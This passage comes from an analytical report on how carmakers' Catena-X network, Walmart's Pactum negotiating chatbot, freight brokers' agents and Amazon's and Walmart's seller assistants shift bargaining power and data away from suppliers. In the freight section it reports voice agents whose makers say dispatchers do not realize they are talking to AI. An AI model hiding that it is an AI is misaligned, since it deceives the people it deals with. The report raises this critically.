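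The supplier must also pay a fee based on its revenue, its use of the network and the number of firms it exchanges data with, and it needs an app for the certificates. Cofinity-X evidently gets complaints, because its FAQ includes a hypothetical supplier's question about why "now you even have to pay for it". For a firm with one or two customers on the network, exchanging certificates alone probably isn't worth the cost.

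BMW Group's *The alliance for secure and cross company data exchange* promised that small firms could join Catena-X quickly and spend little on equipment. MHP, which sells connections to the network, admits that early members had to run a complex IT project, but says that a supplier can now make its first data exchange in less than a day.

Germany's government is now paying small firms to join Catena-X. *€23 million Data Space Accelerator launched to fast-track SME integration* (2026) describes payments of up to €15,000 for starting to exchange certificates and another €15,000 for a further use, such as carbon footprints. Companies must finish the work during 2026. If the whole budget went to single payments of €15,000, about 1,500 firms would receive one. Carmakers offer training and support, but taxpayers are covering much of the subsidy that Iacovou and colleagues had advised buyers using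 EDI to pay.

The larger gains come from uses other than certificates. Catena-X reports that one mid-sized supplier saves more than €10,000 on each carbon footprint calculation. In another case, data from the network narrowed a search for a faulty electrical component from 1.4 million vehicles to 14. Catena-X picked these examples to attract members. The carmaker probably kept much of the benefit in the second case, although a supplier that would have had to pay for a recall also gains.

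### Whether suppliers must join

The carmakers' public statements differ in how firmly they demand Catena-X.

| Carmaker | Public position | Status for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | Registration has been part of its procurement process since April 2025 | Required in practice for new business |
| Volkswagen | Will require a commitment to Catena-X in new contracts | Requirement announced in September 2025 |
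| Mercedes-Benz | Backs Catena-X as the industry's new standard | Expected |

BMW avoids the word "mandatory". BMW Group's *On the way to a digitally connected supply chain with Catena-X* (2025) calls registration an "integral part" of procurement, which Auto Innovations' *Digital Supply Chain Standards for the Automotive Industry* (2025) restates as a "mandatory step". Cofinity-X tells suppliers that they can upload certificates to qualify for all future tenders. When Procurement Magazine (2026) asked BMW's purchasing chief, Nicolai Martin, about suppliers that were not following, he replied that those who wanted to "secure their business" had to be data-ready, so a supplier would be unwise to treat data readiness as optional.

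Volkswagen's procurement chief, Dirk Große-Loheide, spoke more bluntly about new contracts at the 2025 Munich motor show, according to Catena-X. But Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025* still called Catena-X an "upcoming" system.

These are all announcements and guides for suppliers, not contract clauses, and carmakers keep much of their contract language confidential, so the penalty for refusing is unclear. MHP expects that firms outside the network will not lose their place in supply chains "overnight" but will spend more on answering customers' requests one by one.

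### Shared costs and shared pressure

Suppose a bracket maker earns €30,000 a year from each of two carmakers, before the cost of connecting to them. Each carmaker requires it to use a different system, which costs the maker €25,000 a year to run. The maker accepts both systems, because each customer still leaves it €5,000, and it keeps €10,000 in total. If the carmakers share one system, the maker pays the €25,000 only once and keeps €35,000.

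Now the carmakers add requirements to the shared system until it costs €50,000 a year. Neither carmaker could have imposed that cost alone, because the supplier would have given up a customer worth €30,000. Refusing the shared system would mean losing both customers, so the supplier pays and is left with €10,000 again. The shared standard helps the supplier only if the buyers don't use up the saving with new demands.

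Covisint did not save suppliers money, because the carmakers kept their private systems. Suppliers stayed wary of it mainly because they feared the carmakers would buy jointly, though no regulator established that the carmakers had fixed prices there. Catena-X comes closer to saving suppliers money, since one connection can serve several customers. However, BMW says that the interfaces to existing customer portals will remain, but that suppliers should need to spend much less time on them.

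Catena-X is also asking suppliers for more data. Cofinity-X describes certificates as an entry point, with parts tracing, carbon footprints and battery records to follow. The law would require some of this anyway. The European Union's battery passport, a digital record of a battery's origin and materials, becomes compulsory in February 2027. A supplier that must provide the data is better off doing so once. But when carmakers ask for more than the law requires, a supplier cannot avoid this by switching from one Catena-X member to another.

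A connection that works with several customers makes hold-up less likely. Competition law also restricts what carmakers may learn about one another's dealings, and S&P Global says Catena-X is designed to work within those limits.

### AI on the network, and protocols for agents

AI plays a modest part in Catena-X so far. T-Systems, an IT company that connects suppliers to the network, offers software that helps them prepare their certificates, and said in October 2026 that hundreds of customers were using it. Suppliers don't have to use it, since Cofinity-X's marketplace offers other certificate apps. In September, Catena-X (2026) included groups on trusted AI and digital purchase orders in its list of working groups. An agent could eventually use the orders, but these groups are developing standards, not software that bargains with suppliers.

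Agents from different companies will also need a common way to communicate. Two open protocols, published rules that any developer may use, now cover much of this. The Model Context Protocol connects an AI model to outside tools and data, so a supplier's agent could use it to check stock or look up a production schedule. Agent2Agent lets agents built by different companies find out what each other can do, then exchange messages and tasks. A retailer's agent could use it to ask a shelving maker's agent for a quotation.

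AI and software companies created the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Anthropic released the first in 2024 and gave it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Google announced Agent2Agent in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, with backing from companies including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Salesforce and SAP.

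These backers mostly sell software, so the protocols are less likely than Covisint to bring competing buyers together. But Amazon also buys from a great many suppliers, and SAP sells purchasing software to large companies. Small suppliers can use the protocols for free and propose changes, but have little influence over them.

The protocols would save a supplier only part of the cost of serving several buyers' agents. They standardize how a message travels between agents but not what a quotation must contain, whereas EDI's standards defined the fields of an order or invoice. One buyer could still demand a breakdown of costs and another a catalog in its own format. Agent2Agent also does not check that an agent represents the company it claims to, while Cofinity-X verifies each business before admitting it. According to T-Systems, the International Data Spaces Association argues in a position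 paper that networks like Catena-X have already solved these problems of identity and access. The association promotes these networks, but verified identity would matter to a supplier whose agent can accept orders.

A buyer can also support an open protocol and still require suppliers to deal with its own agent, on its own terms. The shelving firm could then use the same software to connect to ten chains but still have to deal with ten agents, each with its own price limits. If rival chains instead hired the same company to run their agents, that company could see what the firm had conceded to each of them, even though every message used an open protocol.

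## Software that negotiates with suppliers at Walmart and other large buyers

Some large buyers already hire the same company, Pactum, to run their negotiations. Pactum, which makes Walmart's chatbot, started in 2019 and has engineering offices in Estonia. Its *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* says it has more than 50 large clients with $55 billion of spending, including Walmart, the grocery group Ahold Delhaize USA, the manufacturer Honeywell and the German retailer Otto Group. Most of what outsiders know about how suppliers fare comes from Walmart.

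### One negotiation at Walmart

Walmart first tried the software on suppliers that its buyers rarely spoke to. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarizes a Harvard Business Review article about the pilot, which ran for three months at Walmart Canada with 89 suppliers, five buyers and staff from finance, treasury and legal. The suppliers provided things Walmart uses itself, such as fleet services and shopping carts. Their standard contracts often went unnegotiated because each was too small to justify a buyer's time. Walmart also had accurate records of their payment terms, which made them a good test group according to ASCM, a professional association for supply chain managers.

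Suppose one such supplier repairs shopping carts for $100,000 a year. Before the firm hears anything, Walmart's staff decide what they want from it. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how Pactum's negotiation experts helped clients specify the price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees they wanted, the trade-offs they would accept, and the limits the software must not cross. Fortune (2019) reported that the software could also estimate a client's preferences from its existing contracts. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* now promises clients an estimate of the savings before they contact any suppliers.

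The repair firm then receives an invitation to a text chat. The chatbot asks the firm to choose between alternatives, and the answers show what the firm values most. Walmart might pay sooner in return for a lower price. It might also agree to give 60 days' written notice before ending the contract, where the existing terms let it end the contract at any time, or offer the firm a chance to sell it more. The firm can make counteroffers. In an example that Pactum uses to advertise year-end campaigns, the agent asks a supplier for a 2 percent discount and the supplier offers 1.5 percent. The agent accepts because 1.5 percent is within the buyer's range, and the supplier never learns whether 1 percent would have been enough.

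A person signs for the repair firm, but Walmart's staff don't have to read the deal first because they gave their approval when they set the limits. MIT Sloan Management Review notes that the buyer "steps out of the process" once the software is running. Pactum (2025) reports that its agents negotiated and signed their fastest deal in 87 seconds. If the firm wants something outside the limits, the software passes the case to the buyer's staff.

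Taking part costs the repair firm very little. Pactum's *5 Reasons Why Suppliers Prefer Negotiating with AI* (2026) says that suppliers can respond from a phone, in their own language, without training or new software. EDI and radio tags required suppliers to spend money before they saw any benefit. The repair firm has made no such investment, so the software does little to lock it in, and its potential losses depend on the terms it accepts.

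### Whether suppliers can refuse

Using the chatbot appears to be optional for Walmart's suppliers. Walmart invites them, about a third do not reach an agreement, and the published accounts mention no penalty for declining. A supplier that declines may be asked again, however, since Pactum's clients can restart the negotiation with one click.

Walmart has a stricter rule for its own staff. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, its buyers must consider automating every negotiation, through either an online auction or the chatbot, and must document their reasons if they opt out. A supplier could therefore lose its human contact without being required to use the software, because its buyer stopped documenting reasons to opt out.

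Other buyers' systems vary in whether suppliers must use them. Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* calls the software Honeywell's "new standard for supplier negotiations", so Honeywell's suppliers are probably expected to use it, though 20 percent of those contacted did not engage. Fairmarkit, a rival vendor, makes negotiation optional. Its instructions for suppliers, *Negotiation Round*, explain that an AI assistant called KIT will ask them to confirm that they are willing to negotiate before it discusses price or payment. But by then the supplier has already submitted a quote and is competing for the order, so it may reasonably worry about how a refusal will look. Fairmarkit doesn't tell suppliers how a refusal will be viewed.

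### The 2021 chatbot and today's agents

Walmart's early results came from a more limited product than the one Pactum sells now. In 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review described the negotiation tools as "deterministic", meaning they could not produce unexpected results. The chatbot presented options that the buyer's staff had approved, and a person at the supplier chose one or made a counteroffer.

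In ITKeyMedia's *Estonian-born Pactum raised a USD 54M Series C round*, Pactum's chief executive, Kaspar Korjus, says that one part of the newer agents' software interprets the supplier's language, another models the trade-offs, and a third selects the negotiating tactic. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes Walmart's current deployment as agents built on large language models, which handle small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

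Such agents should handle unexpected offers better than the earlier chatbot did. But the buyer's staff still set the limits, and Pactum's current material still mentions translating "flows" for suppliers, which suggests that some conversations follow a prepared route.

### What Walmart and Pactum have reported

In the Canadian pilot, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of suppliers, against a target of 20 percent. Negotiations took 11 days on average and saved Walmart 1.5 percent of the spending negotiated. Talking Logistics gives the 64 percent as a share of the 100 suppliers Walmart invited, while ASCM gives it as a share of those that took part. If ASCM is right, 89 participants would mean 57 agreements instead of 64.

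Later figures are higher. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* reports a January 2023 press release in which Pactum said the chatbot closed deals with 68 percent of Walmart's suppliers and saved 3 percent on average. Later in 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review put Walmart's average savings from the chatbot at 7 to 10 percent.

| Period | Agreements | Buyer's savings | Source of the figures |
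|---|---|---|---|
| Up to April 2021 | Not given | 2.8–6.8% "in profitability" per deal | Pactum's cofounder, quoted by Kahn |
| Canadian pilot | 64% | 1.5% | Walmart's pilot, through Talking Logistics |
| January 2023 | 68% | 3% | Pactum's press release |
| Later in 2023 | Not given | 7–10% | Researchers who studied Walmart |
| Current | Not given | 1–7% across clients and uses | Pactum |

Only Walmart and Pactum hold the contracts, so even the researchers probably relied on the companies' own calculations. The software may have improved between 2021 and 2023, but Walmart also extended it to mid-tier suppliers, which may have had more room to make concessions. A "gain in profitability" can also include things other than a lower price.

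None of these accounts has a control group. The suppliers' old terms were standard and rarely open to discussion, so the savings are measured against no negotiation at all. Walmart could have sent a one-line email offering faster payment for a small discount, and some suppliers would presumably have accepted. To measure what the software adds, Walmart would have to assign a random half of the suppliers to the chatbot and send the email to the rest. This would cost much less than its test of radio tags, for which it paid for matched control stores.

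The accounts also omit the suppliers that refused. If the 1.5 percent saving covers only completed deals, and the others would have been of similar size, Walmart saved about 1 percent of the spending it tried to negotiate. Pactum currently reports that 63 percent of the suppliers it contacts start a negotiation. Some of the rest may have refused because they had nothing to concede, and some may never have seen the email. Pactum checks and reroutes contact details, so outdated addresses are evidently a common problem.

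The most serious omission is the suppliers' profits. If the repair firm makes a 5 percent profit on its $100,000 of work, a 1.5 percent discount costs it $1,500, or 30 percent of its $5,000 profit. It may have received something worth more in return, such as a longer notice period that lets it hire another mechanic. MIT Sloan Management Review lists better termination conditions, early payment and growth opportunities among suppliers' gains, but does not estimate their value.

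Pactum reported in 2025 that spending handled by its agents had grown by 489 percent and that its largest deal was worth $140.5 million, far more than the small contracts of the pilot. It also says that its campaign agents, which make the same request to many of a client's suppliers, have run more than 50,000 negotiations and won more than $21 million in discounts, or about $420 per negotiation. In 2021, according to Kahn, one of Pactum's pricing plans charged clients $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each success. The prices may have changed, but discounts this small would hardly have covered them. Unless a few large clients received most of the discounts, buyers must gain mainly from something else in these campaigns, and the first benefit Pactum advertises is longer payment terms.

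### Thirty-five days

Retellings of the pilot differ over the payment terms. Talking Logistics, following the original article, says that Walmart extended them "to an average of 35 days". This can easily be misread as an extension *by* 35 days, which would be a much larger concession.

The repair firm waits for its money after doing the work, and meanwhile it has to borrow or use its own cash. If that cash costs it 10 percent a year, waiting 35 extra days for $100,000 costs:

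$100,000 × 10% × 35/365 ≈ $960

The $960 is nearly two-thirds of the $1,500 discount, but the firm would bear the full cost only if Walmart had previously paid at once. If Walmart used to pay after 30 days and now pays after 35, the extra five days cost the firm about $140. The pilot's average doesn't show how long Walmart took to pay suppliers before, so $960 is the upper limit for a firm now paid after 35 days.

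Later extensions are larger. Pactum says that the median gain is 30 days "where suppliers improved their terms", meaning that they agreed to wait longer for payment. In one of its illustrations, a supplier moves from 30 days to 75 in return for an invitation to every future request for bids. For the repair firm, the extra 45 days would cost about $1,230 a year, and Walmart would permanently owe it about $12,300 more than before. The firm might never get anything back, because an invitation to bid doesn't guarantee an order.

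Longer payment terms are usually a poor trade, even when both sides bargain honestly, because large companies can borrow more cheaply than their suppliers. If Walmart borrows at 5 percent, 35 extra days are worth $480 to it but cost the firm $960, so Walmart would not pay enough to compensate the firm. If Walmart instead paid 20 days sooner, the firm would save about $550 and Walmart would lose about $270, so a $400 discount would leave both better off.

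A well-designed agent would therefore offer to pay small suppliers early, and MIT Sloan Management Review gives this trade as an example of what buyers can program. Pactum advertises it too, but puts extending payment terms "with every supplier" at the top of its page. Buyers may want longer terms because they keep the cash until they pay. Pactum calculates that ten more days on $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million.

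### Why suppliers preferred the software

Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Walmart had found nearly three out of four suppliers preferred negotiating with the chatbot to negotiating with a person. Pactum and the trade press now give higher figures. Procurement Magazine (2026) gives 80 percent, Pactum's website gives 82 percent, from a campaign to standardize payment terms, and Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) gives 85 percent. These may come from separate surveys, but none of the accounts includes the wording of the question or the number of suppliers who answered it.

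Pactum's 2023 release said that 83 percent of Walmart's suppliers found the chatbot easy to use. But MIT Sloan Management Review reported that 67 percent found it easy to use and 83 percent liked being able to make a counteroffer. One of the two sources may have matched the 83 percent figure to the wrong question.

If Walmart surveyed only the 68 percent of suppliers that reached a deal, the three-quarters who preferred the software would be about half (51 percent) of those it approached, and it would not know what the suppliers that reached no deal thought. Suppliers also have reason to be polite when a large customer surveys them.

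Even so, many suppliers probably did like negotiating with the chatbot. Most had previously received a standard contract and no conversation. CWI's *Negotiating with a robot* points out that buyers do not negotiate over goods such as shopping carts every day. Without the chatbot, the repair firm would realistically have had no negotiation at all, so a chance to ask for earlier payment or more work was an improvement. The chatbot would also have compared well with a slow human buyer who answered one email in three. Pactum reports that 90 percent of suppliers at the distributor Veritiv called it their easiest negotiation ever. An easy negotiation benefits a small firm, though the firm may still agree to a bad price.

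The survey is much less informative about suppliers that used to have a human buyer. A firm that spent eleven years building a relationship with a purchasing manager loses something the repair firm never had. According to Gizmodo's *Walmart Uses AI to Negotiate Shopping Cart Prices With Suppliers*, Walmart executive Darren Carithers told Bloomberg that the software was like self-checkout, which some customers love while others want to see a person. A case study from the Thunderbird School of Global Management reports that Walmart and Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had difficulty maintaining supplier relationships during their pilots.

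Pactum argues that removing personal relationships makes the process fairer, since suppliers no longer gain from a confident manner or an old friendship. This is plausible for newcomers. Pactum also says that suppliers do not get worse terms, because all of them go through the same process and are judged by the same criteria, but the same process can still give every supplier worse terms.

### If no human can be reached

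Pactum's software currently sends unusual cases to a human buyer. Suppose Walmart ended this practice. The repair firm's wages have risen and it can't continue for less than $103,000, but Walmart has set the limit at $100,000. Today, a buyer might look at the wage figures and raise the limit. Without that review, the limit becomes a final offer of the kind Schelling described, and the firm must accept a loss or leave.

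Walmart could lose money too. If the next-best repair firm charges $106,000, refusing to pay this one $103,000 costs Walmart $3,000. A buyer therefore has a reason to keep staff available to deal with suppliers that are expensive to replace, but much less reason to do so for others. The suppliers with the worst alternatives to selling to the buyer would probably lose their human contact first.

A supplier may need to resolve problems unrelated to price, such as a wrong delivery address entered by the buyer, a clause the agent has misinterpreted, or an unsafe part that Walmart needs to know about. The supplier can sort these out in an afternoon if it has someone to phone. If it can reach only the agent, it depends on the buyer having anticipated the problem, because the agent can act only within its authority.

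Closing the route would still change little for the smallest suppliers, since most of them had nobody to call before. It would matter more to larger suppliers, and the evidence on how far Walmart has extended the chatbot is contradictory. Talking Logistics reported that Walmart had extended it to mid-tier suppliers, transport rates and some goods for resale. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Walmart used it only for equipment, not for the goods it sells. More recently, Revilla and Saenz describe Walmart using AI to negotiate restocking terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items, and give this as an example of fully autonomous negotiation. Procurement Magazine (2026) mentions payment terms and price discounts.

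### One vendor, many buyers

Walmart and Ahold Delhaize USA compete for grocery shoppers, and both use Pactum's software to negotiate with suppliers. A firm that repairs carts for both would deal with Pactum's software in both negotiations. Pactum says its system records every offer, counteroffer and decision so the buyer can audit them.

The records contain more than prices. Jacob Gorm Larsen, then head of digital procurement at Maersk, told Kahn that making suppliers choose between alternatives shows what each side values much better than a price auction does. Pactum reports that after Veritiv introduced the agents, supplier records that had been incomplete for years filled up "almost overnight". This is data extraction in the sense used here, although suppliers hand over much of the data willingly and can gain from doing so when the agent finds a trade that suits them.

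Pactum can learn two kinds of things from these negotiations, and they matter very differently to suppliers. It can learn how people negotiate in general, for example that small firms respond better to an offer of early payment than to one of higher volume. Pactum's cofounder Martin Rand said in 2021 that the system had improved in this way. It could also learn how a specific supplier negotiates, for example that one repair firm refuses 3 percent twice and then accepts it. Pactum says its agents use "historical negotiation outcomes" and benchmarks, but does not say whether one client's outcomes inform another client's negotiations. The sources do not show that Pactum passes one client's supplier data to another.

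The second kind of learning would be expensive for the firm. Suppose a new buyer values a repair contract at $100,000 and knows only that the firm's lowest acceptable price is between $80,000 and $100,000, with every figure equally likely. If the buyer makes a single final offer, its best choice is $90,000, which half of such firms would accept. A firm that would do the work for $84,000 then earns $6,000. If the agent has already learned that this firm accepted $85,000 from another buyer, it offers $85,000, and the firm earns $1,000.

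Better information could also save some deals. A firm that needed $95,000 would turn down the offer of $90,000, even though the work was worth more than $95,000 to the buyer. An agent with this information would offer slightly more than $95,000, and both sides would gain. But the buyer would get most of the benefit in either case, because the firm has no comparable record of what the buyer has paid others.

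Buyers would not need to talk to each other for this kind of sharing to happen, and the supplier would have no way to detect it. Pactum holds recognized data security certifications, which cover how well it protects the records. A supplier would also want to know whether Pactum's contract with each client forbids reusing the records, but the supplier is not a party to that contract.

One of Pactum's pricing plans and one of its investors give suppliers further reason to ask. Under a plan that Kahn described in 2021, Pactum took 25 percent of the client's first-year gains, with the annual fee deducted, so it earned more when suppliers conceded more. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pactum raises $54M for its procurement automation platform* (2025), Maersk, a Pactum client, backed an earlier $20 million funding round. An investor does not automatically see other clients' data, but a trucking firm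 that carries goods for both Maersk and another Pactum client may still want written assurance of that.

Pactum has competitors, so the information is spread across several vendors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* names Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit as vendors that manage negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. The same study reports that stronger agents took more value from weaker ones in a marketplace experiment. Suppliers that get their own agents could therefore still be at a disadvantage, because the buyers' vendors may have better ones.

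### Freight brokers and small carriers

Small trucking companies also negotiate with software. Maersk mainly uses its chatbot for inland transport, on routes with too little traffic for an auction. Maersk awards a region to one carrier in advance, and the chatbot negotiates with that carrier when the company needs a truck.

Freight brokers buy transport from carriers every day and resell it to companies with goods to move. They keep the difference, so they gain by paying carriers less. A truck without a load earns nothing, so a carrier that still has an empty truck late in the day has few good alternatives to the broker's offer.

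*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) presents a negotiating agent for freight brokers. Two of the three researchers work for one such broker, Transportation Insight/NTG. A formula sets every price, and the language model only puts the decisions into words. This keeps costs down and prevents a carrier from using a clever message to trick the model into a higher rate.

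For each load, the broker has a floor, where it starts, and a target, the rate it is prepared to move toward. The gap between them as a percentage of the floor is the spread. After a fraction *t* of the available rounds, the broker offers:

offer = floor + t^(1/β) × (target − floor), where β = 3 ÷ spread

The larger the spread, the smaller β becomes, and the longer the broker waits before conceding. If a load has a floor of $1,800 and a target of $1,818, the spread is 1 percent and β is 3. Halfway through the talks, the broker offers about $1,814, most of the way to its target. If the target is instead $1,980, the spread is 10 percent, β is 0.3 and the halfway offer is about $1,818. The carrier hears almost the same offer in both cases, but in the second the broker can still add $162, so a driver who stops negotiating halfway through loses more when the spread is larger.

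The design includes one protection for carriers, which is that the broker never withdraws an offer to make a lower one. A simple formula could do so if market prices changed during a conversation. Nguyen and colleagues tested the agent in 115,125 simulated negotiations on invented loads, with both simple programs and language models playing the carriers. It saved the broker about as much as an agent that let a language model choose the prices. They reported no results from real carriers.

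Some brokers already use AI agents that negotiate by phone. FreightCaviar's *HappyRobot.ai* describes a voice agent that brokers use to agree rates with carriers, and quotes one of the agent's makers as saying that dispatchers "don't even realize they're talking to AI". Fairmarkit's KIT, by contrast, introduces itself as an AI assistant. Dispatchers who don't realize they're talking to AI wouldn't know to ask for a person. Carriers also can't decide whether to use the agent, although they can call another broker.

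The largest American broker, C.H. Robinson, describes agents that call carriers about missed pickups and lost tracking signals, but not agents that bargain over rates. It says that carriers can still count on its human representatives. In September 2025, one agent captured 318,000 tracking updates from a single type of phone call, according to S&P Global (2025), and the company said that its systems previously had no access to this data. Tracking updates do not reveal what a carrier would accept, but an agent that handled rate calls could record every figure a dispatcher mentioned, including on loads the carrier turned down.

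## Assistants and automated terms for suppliers at Walmart and Amazon

Walmart and Amazon have far more suppliers than their staff could phone, and now offer AI assistants that answer suppliers' questions and do some of their routine work. A supplier that uses these assistants reveals a good deal about its business to them, although they do not negotiate contracts as Pactum's agents do.

A firm can deal with Amazon as a vendor or a seller. A vendor sells goods to Amazon, which then sets the price that shoppers pay. A seller uses Amazon's website to sell to shoppers, sets its own prices and pays Amazon fees. Amazon often competes with these sellers on the same website. Walmart also deals with both groups, and calls them suppliers and marketplace sellers.

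### Walmart's portals and Marty

Retail Link, a web portal that Walmart opened in the early 1990s, shows suppliers how their goods are selling. In early 2024 Walmart added a second site, Supplier One. In *Supplier One in Retail Link*, Nance describes it as the site where suppliers list products, follow orders, keep their bank details and see forecasts of store demand up to 24 months ahead. Suppliers have to learn both, since Walmart told them in a flyer that Supplier One was "NOT a replacement for Retail Link".

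The portals also apply Walmart's terms. Suppose a maker of yoga mats invoices Walmart for 1,000 mats at $10 each, and Walmart's records show that 960 arrived. Walmart deducts $400 from the payment. The maker sees the deduction in Supplier One, looks up the payment in a second app and files a dispute, with proof of delivery, in a third. If this takes a bookkeeper two hours and costs $60, it is worth doing to recover $400. If Walmart's records showed only three mats missing, disputing the $30 deduction would lose the maker money, even if all the mats had arrived.

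Suppliers can still reach people at Walmart. Analysts there process the paperwork for disputes, according to Nance, and Retail Link has a help desk that suppliers can email. Supplier One has a support chatbot and lets suppliers file a ticket if the chatbot doesn't help.

Walmart's *All in on Agents* introduced Marty in July 2025 as a single agent to help suppliers, sellers and advertisers join Walmart, manage orders and run advertising campaigns. Most of the detail published since then concerns advertising. In January 2026 Walmart was testing Marty with firms that pay to appear in its search results. According to Digital Commerce 360, these advertisers could ask Marty about bids, keywords and billing, and receive recommendations and alerts. Walmart planned to offer it to all such advertisers within months.

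Walmart has a conflict of interest in advising advertisers, because it earns what they spend. Suppose two soup makers each bid $1 a click for the top position in a search, and the assistant advises both to bid $1.20. If they do, neither gets more clicks, and Walmart collects 20 percent more. The jam makers had the same problem when both joined the chain's network. There is no sign that Marty gives such advice, and advertisers who lost money on it would presumably stop listening. But neither soup maker can see what the assistant recommends to the other.

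### Vendors at Amazon

Amazon's vendors use a portal called Vendor Central. Software forecasts demand and issues most of Amazon's orders through the portal, and vendors confirm how much they will ship. Software also sets many of the retail prices, often by following other shops' prices.

Vendors still negotiate their yearly terms with a person, whom Amazon calls a vendor manager. These talks took an average of 3.2 months in 2025, according to *Success strategies for Amazon vendor negotiations in 2026* by Heubel, who used to manage product categories at Amazon and now sells advice to vendors. Heubel says Amazon tends to overlook what vendors lose through penalties, unpaid invoices, mistaken promotional deductions and claims of missing goods, and advises vendors to add up these losses before the talks begin.

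Amazon can pressure a vendor by stopping orders or removing the main purchase button from its products. Heubel points out that vendors can push back by cutting their advertising and promotions or shipping only part of what Amazon orders. That is realistic for Nestlé or Mars, which Heubel dealt with while at Amazon, but much less so for a maker of yoga mats whose products few shoppers would miss.

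Some agreements tie what a vendor earns to Amazon's own pricing. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported in January 2026 that Amazon had paid some vendors more for products hit by tariffs in 2025, in return for a guaranteed minimum margin. For example, Amazon might buy a blender for $60 and sell it for $100 with a guaranteed margin of 30 percent. If its software then cuts the price to $80 to match another shop, Amazon makes $20 on each blender, $4 less than the guarantee, and the vendor must pay the difference even though it had no say in the new price.

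Consultants who negotiate for vendors told the newspaper that Amazon was now trying to take back the higher prices and asking for discounts of up to 30 percent. Amazon replied that its yearly cycle had not changed and that it tries to take account of the pressures on vendors. Amazon's staff still conduct the talks, so negotiating with a person doesn't guarantee a vendor easier terms.

### Sellers at Amazon

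Amazon launched Seller Assistant in 2023 as a chatbot that answered sellers' questions, and in September 2025 it added the ability to act with the seller's permission. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) is Amazon's announcement that the assistant can now also run continuously, checking stock, rivals' prices and account warnings while the seller is logged out. It can reorder goods and change prices within limits the seller sets, and it keeps a record of what it did. It also remembers each seller's pricing patterns, stock cycles and growth goals.

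In *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows*, Rijo (2026) asked who approves what the software does while sellers sleep. In effect, the seller approves it in advance by setting the limits, as Walmart's staff do for their chatbot. Suppose a seller buys mats for $9, pays $7 each in fees and shipping, and sells them for $20. If the assistant cuts the price to $17 overnight to match a rival and sells 200, the seller makes $200 instead of $800. The early 2025 version of Amazon's standard contract for American sellers made them responsible for anything they did based on Amazon's suggestions. That version predates the overnight feature, but a seller who had set a minimum price of $17 would have little ground for complaint.

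The contract directs sellers with problems to a support team they can contact through the site or by email. Amazon's *Seller Assistant* quotes a user who likens the tool to "having a dedicated Amazon support agent", which suggests that a small seller doesn't normally have one. Walmart gives its marketplace sellers a similar assistant that answers at any hour. It also runs an advisory program for sellers that, according to Chain Drug Review, lets them communicate directly with Walmart's leaders.

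| System | Who uses it | Status in late 2026 | How to reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail Link and Supplier One | Walmart's suppliers | Required in practice | Help desk, tickets, the firm's buyer |
| Marty | Walmart's suppliers, sellers and advertisers | Optional | Walmart's existing help desk and staff |
| Vendor Central | Amazon's vendors | Required in practice | Vendor manager, at least for yearly talks |
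| Seller Assistant | Amazon's sellers | Optional | Seller support team |

Neither company presents its AI assistant as compulsory, but suppliers must use the companies' portals to manage their orders and payments. If Walmart or Amazon later moved a necessary task from the portal into the assistant, the assistant would become compulsory even if the company never announced the change.

### Whether the tools help suppliers

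Amazon and Walmart both argue that the tools cut paperwork and give small firms help that only large ones could afford. This is partly plausible, since Amazon now gathers more than 100 measures of a seller's business that it used to spread over 15 reports. A one-person firm that forgets to check its stock loses sales, and Seller Assistant costs nothing extra.

Westmoreland reports that the assistant is available to more than 90 percent of Amazon's sellers, that hundreds of thousands use it, and that they accept its recommendations over 90 percent of the time. Amazon has millions of sellers, so most of them apparently don't use it. Sellers may accept the recommendations because they are good, or because many are obvious, such as reordering a product that is about to run out. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether sellers earned more.

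Walmart has a sales figure for a different product, Scintilla, its subscription service that gives suppliers data on sales, shoppers and web traffic. Chain Store Age's *Walmart to provide new AI capabilities to suppliers* (2025) described a planned chat tool that would explain what each measure means and how to use it. Prosper Show's *Walmart's Inspire Event Touts "Insights Technology"* (2025) quotes Walmart as saying that subscribers' total sales rose by 15 percent and that they outpaced their peers. But suppliers that were already growing, or that employed an analyst, would have been more likely to subscribe.

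Walmart's own buyers also have AI tools, including Wally, which helps staff choose and price what the stores sell (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Souza (2026), in *The Supply Side*, reports a webinar at which Cheryl Yarbrough of the consultancy New Nexus Group said that retailers now spot falling deliveries or inconsistent prices within hours, while most brands find out weeks later. Yarbrough expected slow brands to lose priority before anyone phoned them. The speakers sell services to suppliers and gain from alarming them, but a buyer who learns of a problem before the supplier does have an advantage when they meet.

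So a supplier can save time with these tools and still be worse informed relative to the buyer than when both worked from last month's report.

### What a supplier reveals

Amazon already sees a seller's prices, sales and fees, but it doesn't normally see what the seller paid for the goods, which was $9 for the yoga mats. If the seller uploads a cost sheet and asks the assistant to find its most profitable products, Amazon gets that figure too.

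Amazon can learn almost as much from the limits a seller sets. A seller who tells the assistant never to go below $17 gives Amazon a good clue to its reservation price. If the usual price is $20, this suggests that Amazon could raise the seller's fees by up to $3 a mat without driving it away. Under the old arrangement, Amazon could have found this out only by raising the fees and seeing who left. Walmart's negotiating chatbot keeps the buyer's limits secret from the supplier, whereas Amazon's sellers type their own limits into Amazon's system.

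Walmart can also learn from the questions suppliers ask. A supplier that asks Marty how much Walmart would charge if half of its March deliveries were late is probably expecting trouble in March. If it had asked the help desk instead, a person would have answered the call and forgotten it. Walmart evidently keeps at least some record of what advertisers ask the assistant, since it reported in January that 97 percent of their queries had been unique.

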